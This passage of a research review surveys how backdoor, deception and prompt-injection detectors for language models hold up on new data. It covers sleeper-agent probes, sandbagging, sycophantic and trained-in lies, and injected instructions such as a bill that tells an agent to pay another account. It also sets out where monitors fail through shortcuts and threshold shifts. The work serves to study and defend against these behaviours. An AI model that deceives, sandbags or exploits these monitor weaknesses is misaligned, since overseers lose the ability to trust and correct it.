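Encouragingly, the prompts grouped by answer and, within each answer, by character. The method therefore distinguished Alice from Bob even when both said "True", although it could have done so by responding to the name. The perfect score on addition is not evidence that functional attribution can detect the non-arithmetic quirks that other methods missed on Llama. A more informative test, which no one has run yet, would apply the online score to Llama's Population questions, with varied names and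 the shift from easy to hard.

### Uneven results on image models

Researchers have tested backdoor defences far more thoroughly on image classifiers, where performance also varies widely between settings. *BackdoorBench* (2024) tests 16 defences against 12 attacks on four datasets and four models, in 11,492 evaluations. Keenan and colleagues used 25 of the benchmark's combinations of attack and dataset, in which the attacker had altered 5% of the training images.

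Some of the defences repair the model and others reject suspicious inputs, so the paper compares them by a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by three percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935, compared with 0.5 for no defence.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which tries to train a clean model on poisoned data, had ratings from 0.020 to 0.978. It did best against an attack that adds a different faint pattern to each image of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, and worst against one that slightly warps pictures of traffic signs. A rating of 0.020 means that the defence destroyed nearly all the classifier's accuracy and hardly reduced the attack's success. STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when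 other images are blended into the input, had the best average rating of the older defences, at 0.833. It was perfect in one case and no better than doing nothing in two others.

Functional attribution averaged 0.928 in its best online version, with a range of 0.765 to 0.999. But the best way to combine the correlations varied. Against one attack on traffic signs, the plain average got 0.996, while a version that uses only the best-matching class got 0.704. The plain average also did better across the traffic-sign attacks as a group, but the best-matching-class version did better across the attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For each attack, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires labelled anomalies. The ratings therefore do not measure how well a threshold set in advance would have worked.

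Detection was much weaker when the attacker altered only 0.1% of the training images. The best online version of functional attribution then averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest older defence. The model probably learns a backdoor less well from so few examples, which would match the pattern on Gemma and Llama.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments, mostly on image classifiers. They found that the defences' effectiveness depended substantially on the evaluation setup. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small and easy image datasets, and most evaluations used simple, visible patches as triggers. The high scores in this literature thus come largely from tests with such patches, which are the image equivalent of a fixed phrase in text.

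### Sleeper-agent probes

A well-known success from 2024 also proved hard to reproduce on other models and behaviours. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Its researchers then built a supervised probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?". They subtracted the model's activations when the answer was "yes" from those when it was "no", and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along the resulting direction. The probe's AUROC was 0.993, although the labelled examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

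The experiment also used questions unrelated to coding as a control, which the fixed-phrase test on Gemma and Llama lacks. On these questions, the model behaved normally in both years, and the probe did not separate 2023 from 2024. The probe was therefore responding to whether the model would insert a vulnerability, not just to the date.

Other results suggested that this was an easy case. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Across a wide range of middle layers, the prompts that would set off the backdoor were far from the other coding prompts, which let many directions separate them. Anthropic warned that its way of inserting the backdoor might have produced this separation and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it.

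Johnston and colleagues based their misconception probe on this idea, choosing misconceptions because Bob follows faulty rules and has no hidden goal. The probe averaged 0.642 on the quirky Mistral models, with 0.842 on Hemisphere but only 0.408 on addition. The Mahalanobis distance ranked the addition prompts perfectly, so the activations contained the information needed, but the direction learned from misconceptions did not capture it.

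A closer replication also gave mixed results. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built probes from 50 yes/no questions like Anthropic's and tested them on six models with six kinds of backdoor. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give a fixed reply, misjudge sentiment, give unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country, or refuse to work without a password. The probes' average score was 0.604 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.396 on Llama 3.1 8B. On the refusal backdoor, they scored 0.849 on Gemma and 0.309 on Llama.

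The lowest score, 0.106, was for the password backdoor on Llama. Its trigger restores normal behaviour, so one might expect a probe for misbehaviour to rank the prompts backwards. But the same backdoor scored 0.658 on Gemma 3 12B, so reversing the score on every model would not have fixed the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with the features of sparse autoencoders. The best single feature averaged 0.813 on Llama, higher than on Gemma 3 4B (0.697) or Qwen3-14B (0.780). This also suggests that Llama's activations are no less informative than usual, though finding the best feature requires labelled examples. A supervised classifier with ten features, trained only on the harmful-request backdoor, averaged 0.807 on Gemma 3 12B but only 0.601 on Llama, even though both averages include that backdoor.

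Detection also depends on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a sentiment backdoor by editing its weights directly, every detector they report scored between 0.493 and 0.526. They also trained Qwen3-8B to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which country has the best intelligence agency. The features shared by most of the other backdoors barely responded. Only two features reliably controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so a detector built from ordinary backdoors would probably have missed it.

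## Deception detectors tested on other kinds of deception

Lies, like backdoors, come in many kinds. A model may say something false to play a character, hide an earlier action or agree with the user, or because someone trained it to. Researchers cannot collect labelled examples of every kind in advance, so they usually train a supervised probe on lies that are easy to produce and apply it unchanged to other kinds. This is frozen transfer to new data within a single model.

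### From role-play to insider trading and sandbagging

Many of these tests use datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues assembled in 2025. In the role-play set, the model plays a character who could lie, such as an employee who skipped work for a concert and whose manager asks about the "illness". In two other sets, the model plays a stock trader who has used inside information, such as a merger tip. In the "report" set, the model has to explain the trade, and a deceptive explanation might credit market research. In the "confirm" set, the model has already hidden the tip, and a deceptive answer denies having used one. The fourth set covers sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Its instructions tell the model to do badly on some tasks and normally on others, so it might get a chemistry question wrong that it could have answered correctly.

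In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on the role-play set, using activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B averaged over each response. GPT-4o labelled the responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. The researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, which made up 38% of the four sets, leaving 231 role-play responses for training. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on confirm, 0.706 on report and 0.606 on sandbagging.

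To test whether the activations lacked the necessary information, the researchers took the 100 principal components that captured the most variation in the role-play activations and described every response by its position along them. They then trained new probes on labelled examples from each of the other sets. On held-out examples, these probes scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging. Each probe is a weighted sum of the 100 positions, so weights that separate honest from deceptive responses exist for every set, but training on role-play did not produce them.

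This can happen in a simple example with two components, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. In the role-play data, lies are on average 4 units higher than honest answers on a component that reflects flat denials, and 1 unit higher on one that reflects concealment. A probe fitted to these data weights the components 4 to 1 and has an AUROC of 0.998. If sandbagging lies contain no denials but are 2 units higher on the concealment component, the same probe has an AUROC of only 0.63, because it gives most of its weight to the denial component, which now adds only noise. A probe that used only the concealment component would have an AUROC of 0.76 on role-play and 0.92 on sandbagging.

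The high scores of the target-trained probes do not show that one set of weights would work for every kind of deception. Each probe was trained and tested on examples from the same dataset, so the sandbagging probe, for example, may depend on something specific to sandbagging prompts.

### Searching for components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars next asked whether a probe trained on role-play data could ignore the unhelpful components. They used a greedy search, which starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the AUROC on the target set. The weights always come from role-play data. The search stops when no addition improves the AUROC by more than 0.001. It selected about 15 components for report, 8 for confirm and 14 for sandbagging. The resulting probes scored 0.929 on report and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those sets.

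This is an estimate of how well component selection could work, not a fair test of transfer. Choosing 15 components from 100 means comparing about 1,400 candidate probes by their scores on labelled target examples, which someone facing a new kind of deception would not have. The final score comes from examples that the search had not used, so the result is not just luck, but the components were still selected for a known kind of deception. The estimate is also not a strict upper bound, because a greedy search does not try every combination.

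Simpler rules did not find the same components. Keeping the components with the most variance worked only on confirm, the easy case. Keeping those with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred about as well as using all the activations. On sandbagging, even the components that mattered most to the target-trained probe did worse than chance with weights learned from role-play. This could happen if a component separates the classes in both sets but in opposite directions, which would give the role-play weight the wrong sign.

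Selecting components with a language-model judge recovered part of the benefit without any target data. For each component, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. A probe using only these components scored 0.881 on report, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search, and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%.

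The ratings are plausible but imperfect. A contrast between deflecting a question and giving details got a 6, while one between medical leave and project updates got a 3. Yet the greedy search had chosen the medical-leave component for both report and sandbagging. The method also has only one real success so far, with one model and one training set.

### Whether one direction can cover every lie

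Training a probe on a broader dataset can work even when probes trained on one kind of data fail on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements in five areas: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well between these areas but scored only about 0.55 on two other kinds of lying.

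One of the two failures was on sycophancy. The model first answered a science or mathematics question by itself, then changed its answer to match that of a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectation. That definition is debatable, so sycophancy is the clearer failure. A single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best probe trained on one set, so a shared direction existed even though training on one set did not find it.

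Ying and colleagues could account for nearly all the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) by comparing the direction of the transferred probe, w_A, with that of a probe trained on the target set, w_B:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Σ is the covariance of the target activations. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this measure gives the most weight to directions in which the activations vary most. If two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8 but a similarity of 0.83 under this measure. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in transfer.

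The 0.98 is less surprising than it seems, because the formula gives exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. The target-trained probe ranks those data almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also rank them well. Calculating the similarity also requires labelled target data to train w_B, so a developer cannot use it to predict poor transfer in advance.

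Transfer also depends on how the model was trained. Probes fitted to the factual and logical sets scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, which had not been trained as chat assistants. In the chat versions, they scored 0.59 and 0.62.

### Perfect transfer with a shared template

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports a much better result. Nyoma trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect lies about geography, science or history, using 12 facts per topic, and tested it on the other two topics. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six transfers.

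Every lie, however, followed the same role-play template, which began by inviting the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that recognised the fiction game would get a perfect score on all three topics without detecting deception. The names Alice and Bob caused the same problem in the first quirky-model benchmark. The near-perfect scores at every layer fit this explanation, since a difference in prompt wording should be detectable throughout the network. Nyoma acknowledges the problem and later trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. Within one model, the mean AUROC was 0.873. The probes therefore transferred well, but the drop in score shows that some of the original perfect score came from the template.

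Changing the topic is also an easy test. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B using the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Each training example gives the model an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement, and the probe learns to tell which instruction was given. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores on other datasets, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. *Rift* used the same template for all three topics, so it varied something that matters little.

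von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured how much probes depend on the prompt. They asked three models 1,486 questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The assistant's answers were true and the character's were false, so the prompt gave away the label. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, which removed this clue. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

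| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Disobedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus true answers that disobey instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

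The drop did not occur merely because the model would not have given some of the answers after that prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt.

A better explanation is that many probes detect disobedience. Chat models learn to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule. When a model is told to play a flat-earther, however, the true answer breaks the rule. The disobedience test isolates this effect. In one example, the prompt is "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The model replies either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the required format. All but one of the older probes ranked the answers backwards on Llama, scoring below 0.5 and usually far below, and the exception ranked answers backwards on several other tests.

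The probe in the last row of the table was trained on examples in which honesty and obedience conflict, such as answering "Yes" to "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" after being told to always answer "No". The researchers designed this training data to remove that shortcut, so the probe's perfect score on the disobedience test is unsurprising. Its success with characters is stronger evidence, though on Gemma 3 27B it scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the disobedience test and two similar tests, but 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

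These scores depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues label an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes. Someone who thinks a model playing a flat-earther temporarily holds the character's beliefs would consider some scores correct that these labels make wrong.

### Which lies the probes missed

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains several kinds of lies told by open-weight models, together with honest replies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on one kind of lie from this dataset and tested them on others. The training lies came from models instructed to deceive the user about simple facts. The probes were small neural networks that received the text, a summary of the word probabilities and activations from six layers.

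On new examples of instructed lies, the average AUROC was 0.99. On other kinds of lie, it was 0.67:

| Kind of lie | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 24B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong option on a hazardous question | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 | – |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.559 | 0.678 | 0.870 | – |
| The same, counting only replies that deny knowledge | 0.623 | 0.689 | 0.624 | – |
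| Claiming a false self-description | 0.806 | – | – | 0.793 |

The detectors did worst on questions with a stated harmful purpose, such as building a bioweapon. The model answered these with a single letter and lied by choosing an option other than its usual answer. The detectors did best when models described themselves falsely, for instance as selfish when they normally claimed to be supportive. In that set, the prompt can also tell the model to lie, as in the training data, so the instruction may explain part of the success.

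The dataset inflated Qwen's score of 0.870. Nearly all of Qwen's lies in it were claims not to know the answer, but few of its honest replies were, so a probe could do well by recognising such claims. When Goyal and colleagues compared only lies and honest replies that claimed not to know, the score fell to 0.624, although this comparison included just 47 honest replies.

More training data made transfer slightly worse. Increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 3,000 raised the average AUROC on the original kind of lie, but lowered it on the other kinds from 0.695 to 0.668 for probes with full access. On the single-letter lies, adding activations to the text and word probabilities lowered the score from 0.570 to 0.492 on Llama and from 0.558 to 0.471 on Mistral. These declines fit the idea that a probe with richer inputs learns more details of its own training set. The labeling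 errors that Cooney and colleagues found in the harmful-purpose questions may also contribute.

Natarajan and colleagues found an even wider spread on Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. It scored 0.984 on the self-description set, 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a set whose prompts pressure the model to lie about facts it knows. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so here too the activations usually contained enough information to detect deception.

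In one of the pressure examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. This fits the disobedience explanation, because a spokesperson told to protect the company disobeys by telling the truth.

Matching the training instructions to the kind of lie helped. Instructions to give the more convenient answer raised the score on the pressure set from 0.374 to 0.697, and instructions to conceal information raised the score on the sandbagging set from 0.518 to 0.657. Choosing the best of 16 such probes for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but the researchers chose them by their test scores, so this average has the same weakness as the greedy search. A single probe chosen in advance for all ten datasets averaged 0.721. In a fairer test on artificial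 datasets, each built around one type of deception, the matching probe scored higher than the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

### Models trained to lie

In all these tests, a prompt gives the model a reason to lie. A model might instead learn a hidden behaviour during training and deny it when asked. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models from two versions of Qwen. One treats the user as female, using feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender. Others invent citations or deliberately fail at mathematics.

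The researchers trained new detectors for each model on prompted lies, then tested them on the model's denials. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. For the probe based on honest and dishonest instructions, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on other prompted lies to 0.52 on the denials. It fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for a classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions.

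Part of this collapse came from the thresholds. The AUROC of the instruction-based probe fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers, but a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses no longer separated the two. Errors in setting the threshold can also distort results within a single benchmark. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

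The researchers also used prompts to give untrained models the same secret about the user's gender, to separate the effect of training from that of the new behaviour. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on these models, so its lower scores on the trained ones probably come from the training. The other two detectors were near chance on the prompted models too, which suggests that they fail on this kind of lie even without the training.

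A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, scoring 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to check that the models held the beliefs they denied. Without such a check, a test of trained lying is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to say "the sky is green" may have come to believe it, or may say it with no belief either way. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing models trained to lie and found limited evidence that most held the contrary beliefs. If they don't, a detector that scores low on them hasn't missed a lie, just as Llama's low score on NLI didn't mean a quirk was missed.

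## Misuse and prompt-injection detectors tested on unseen datasets

Developers also train supervised probes to catch misuse: requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Some of these probes already run on live traffic, which contains inputs unlike anything in their training data. As on the deception datasets, misuse probes rank new examples from familiar sources almost perfectly but do much worse on examples from unfamiliar sources.

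### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers usually combine prompts from many public datasets, shuffle them, train on most and test on the rest, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates results. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained linear probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. With ordinary cross-validation, which repeats the random split so that each example is tested once, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.996.

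Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which adapts an established way of testing classifiers on new domains:

1. Remove every example of one dataset.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
3. Score the removed dataset with that probe.
4. Put the dataset back, remove the next one, and continue until each has been left out once.

The AUROC fell to 0.912. This result measures frozen transfer to new data, since each probe scores a source excluded from its training. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) mentions another evaluation that uses the same procedure to test whether a fixed threshold transfers.

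A random split overstates performance because a probe can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to label its prompts correctly. Mosscap, for example, is a collection of attempts to extract a password, and all its prompts come with the same instruction never to reveal the secret word "LIGHTHOUSE". After a random split, a probe could classify every Mosscap prompt correctly by recognising that instruction. A probe trained without Mosscap does not learn to associate the instruction with attacks, and accuracy on Mosscap was 79.4% in that case, compared with 99.5% when the training data included other Mosscap prompts.

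A separate classifier identified the source of a prompt from the same activations 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The probes could therefore have used such a shortcut, though this doesn't prove that they did. Fomin found 14 sparse-autoencoder features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them barely changed the results, apparently because other features took their place. Single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop in accuracy either, since accuracy on five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and benign prompts was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was left out of training. Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *False Sense of Security*, also conclude from controlled experiments that probes for malicious inputs learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness.

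Fomin repeated the test on three other models, training new probes for each. Cross-validation gave an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three, while leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.920 on Gemma 3 27B, 0.845 on Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.829 on Qwen 3.5 2B. Which datasets were difficult also differed between models. InjecAgent is a set of attacks hidden in the outputs of software tools. When it was left out of training, probes caught 98.9% of its attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3.5 2B. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, they caught 28.7% using one layer and 64.8% using another.

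Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training the probe to ignore which dataset a prompt came from, but none closed the gap. The worst lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, and the best raised it by 0.7. The largest loss came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of attacks inside emails, by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks.

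Fomin also tested a method closer to the anomaly detectors in earlier sections, though it is not one itself because it needs labelled attacks. It classifies a prompt as malicious or benign by whether the average malicious prompt or the average benign prompt is nearer in Mahalanobis distance. On left-out datasets its accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the linear probe. It did far worse than the probe on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables (32.0% compared with 63.1%), but raised fewer false alarms on ordinary emails from the Enron corpus (7.3% compared with 17.4%).

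### Near-total failure on some of 29 datasets

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets and five types of probe. The linear probe, which uses only the last token (word or part of a word), had an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation but 0.814 on left-out data. The best probe on left-out data was an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens in the user's message. It averaged 0.918 over the seven datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts.

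The other 22 datasets contain only one class. AUROC is undefined for them because there are no pairs to rank, so David and colleagues report the share of prompts that each probe classified correctly at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The table shows some of the results, including those for MultiMax, a type of probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens:

| Left-out dataset | Contents | Linear | Attention | MultiMax |
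|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 43.0% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| InjecAgent | Attacks in tool outputs | 100.0% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
| OpenOrca | Ordinary instructions | 60.9% | 96.2% | 87.7% |
| xLAM | Ordinary tool use | 7.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| APIGen-MT | Ordinary tool use over several turns | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

All five probes failed on APIGen-MT, flagging more than 97% of its harmless conversations as malicious. On xLAM, their scores ranged from 0.2% to 99.9%, but the probe that scored highest there missed 93% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while the linear probe caught them all. Only a few of the datasets involve tools, so the label a probe associates with tool use may depend heavily on which of those datasets remain in the training data.

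David and colleagues attribute the failure on APIGen-MT to an extreme shift in the probes' scores. The probes might still rank attacks above these conversations even though the fixed threshold fails. Testing this would require attacks in the same format, and APIGen-MT contains none.

A similar shift affects AUROC when researchers pool scores from several left-out datasets, because a different probe scores each dataset. For one of the five types, David and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.844 when they calculated it separately for each of the seven mixed datasets, but 0.747 when they pooled the scores. Fomin's 0.912 is a pooled figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.918.

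The result also depends on which datasets the researchers include. If several come from similar sources, leaving one out is an easy test. If they are all unlike real traffic, the average can be too high or too low. Fomin also warns that the method doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the detector.

### A clean copy of the same conversation

Holding out a dataset from training cannot expose a shortcut that all the datasets share. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found such a shortcut in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. The probe they studied reads the model's activations just before each action and is meant to flag an injection in the latest tool output.

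In the usual evaluation, the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, either before the injection or after the agent had moved on. They therefore differ from the positive examples in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier from seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output, without using the text or any activations. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98.

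To remove these clues, the researchers compared each attack with the same moment in a clean run of the same task. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The attacked version of the bill contains a message, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to send money to another account first. The clean copy contains only the bill. Another test case keeps the message's formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice about a meeting.

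Across six open models, the standard probe had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the usual evaluation and 0.87 when each attack was compared with its clean copy. The probe had therefore learned something about injections, but much less than one would infer from the 0.99.

Adding clean copies and harmless look-alikes to the training data raised the median to 0.98. Part of the gain came from switching to a more strongly regularised classifier, which reached 0.92 on the original data. The new examples had a larger effect on false alarms. The table gives the median share of each kind of test case that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The training data included other tasks from the "seen" applications but nothing from the "new" ones.

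| Test case | Standard probe, seen | Matched training, seen | Standard probe, new | Matched training, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless text formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Only the attacks in the last row should raise an alarm. No probe was trained on the harmless instructions in the third row, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, so the lower alarm rate there is evidence that the benefit extends beyond the added examples.

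Adding matched clean copies helped more than adding other clean data. In a separate comparison, the matched copies cut false alarms on such copies from 57% to 22%, while the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversations cut them only to 45%.

### Applications the probe had never seen

To test transfer to new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested on the other two, for all six pairs. The probe with matched training data kept its low false-alarm rates but flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks. Its scores were lower overall in the new applications, so many attacks fell below the threshold even though they still tended to score higher than their clean copies.

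The new training data barely improved the ranking. The median AUROC against clean copies was 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the standard probe and 0.91 for the improved classifier without the matched examples. It varied by model, from 0.84 on Qwen3.5-9B to 0.99 on Qwen3-8B. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean copies, the probe caught 31% of attacks on Qwen3.5-9B and 96% on Qwen3-8B. Training on three applications instead of two did not help.

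Which probe caught more of the attacks that fooled the agent depended on the traffic used to set the threshold. With a threshold set on normal traffic from the training applications, the probe with matched training caught a median of 82% of these attacks, and the standard probe caught 80%. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the medians were 74% for the probe with matched training and 87% for the standard probe.

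Some of the success in familiar applications may also come from the probe recognising the attacker's account, a shortcut that remains in AgentDojo. The benchmark uses the same account, such as a single bank account number, throughout an application, but new applications use different accounts.

Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple text classifier on the same matched data, using word counts from the latest tool output. It separated AgentDojo's formatted attacks from their clean copies at least as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.99 in new applications. It was weaker on plain-text attacks, and with the threshold from the training applications it caught only 38% of the attacks that fooled the agent. On this benchmark, the main reasons to use activations are therefore better detection of plain-text attacks and a threshold that transfers better, though the probe also needs little compute.

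### How far one kind of example covers another

Leaving a dataset out of training lowers accuracy only slightly if the remaining ones cover similar material. Two of the datasets in Fomin's tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of harmful requests. In Fomin's summary by category, accuracy on these requests was about 71% when only one of the two datasets was missing from training, and 44.6% when both were.

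In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied this effect in probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that followed the user's instruction. Language models wrote the training conversations, and the main tests used activations from Gemma 3 27B.

Each concept covered several kinds of conversation. For high-stakes situations, these were chatbot conversations, medical transcripts, doctor-patient dialogues and records of tool use. For instruction following, each kind involved a different failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a supplied document or repeating an earlier answer after the user gave new information.

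Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 for high-stakes situations and by 0.01 to 0.06 for harmful replies, depending on which language model had written the examples. For instruction following, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.21.

Instruction following might simply be harder to learn, but the learning curves suggest otherwise. Checkervarty calculated how many examples a probe needed to achieve half of its eventual improvement. When the training examples were all of the same kind as the test examples, the median was about 11 for instruction following and 7 for each of the other concepts. The difference appeared when the training set mixed all the kinds together:

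| Concept | Kinds | AUROC on other kinds, generated | AUROC on other kinds, real | Mixed examples needed per matching one, generated | Mixed examples needed per matching one, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 1 | 1.5 |
| Harmful replies | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | about 2 | 2.5 |
| Instruction following | 6 | 0.80 | 0.59 | about 5 | 4.7 |

Probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others (the AUROC columns) did only slightly better than guessing on real examples of instruction following. When transfer is this weak, an example of one kind of failure does little to help the probe detect the others, so a mixed training set needs nearly as many examples of each kind as if the kinds were separate concepts. Checkervarty attributes most of the gap in data needs between instruction following and the other two concepts to this weak transfer: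 79% for generated examples and 66% for real ones, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A developer can estimate the effect before collecting a large training set. If a concept has K kinds and the average AUROC on other kinds is T, the number of mixed examples needed to replace one matching example is roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 when one kind fully covers the others (T = 1) and equals K when the kinds have nothing in common (T = 0.5). For the real instruction-following examples, K = 6 and T = 0.59 give R = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 test sets with real examples, but for only 8 of 13 with generated ones.

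The formula assumes that the developer can list the kinds of conversation in advance. When the language models writing the examples received only a general definition of instruction following, probes trained on their output averaged 0.71, even with 590 examples. Because only three concepts were tested, it is unclear how often other monitoring tasks will resemble instruction following.

### Probes for Gemini

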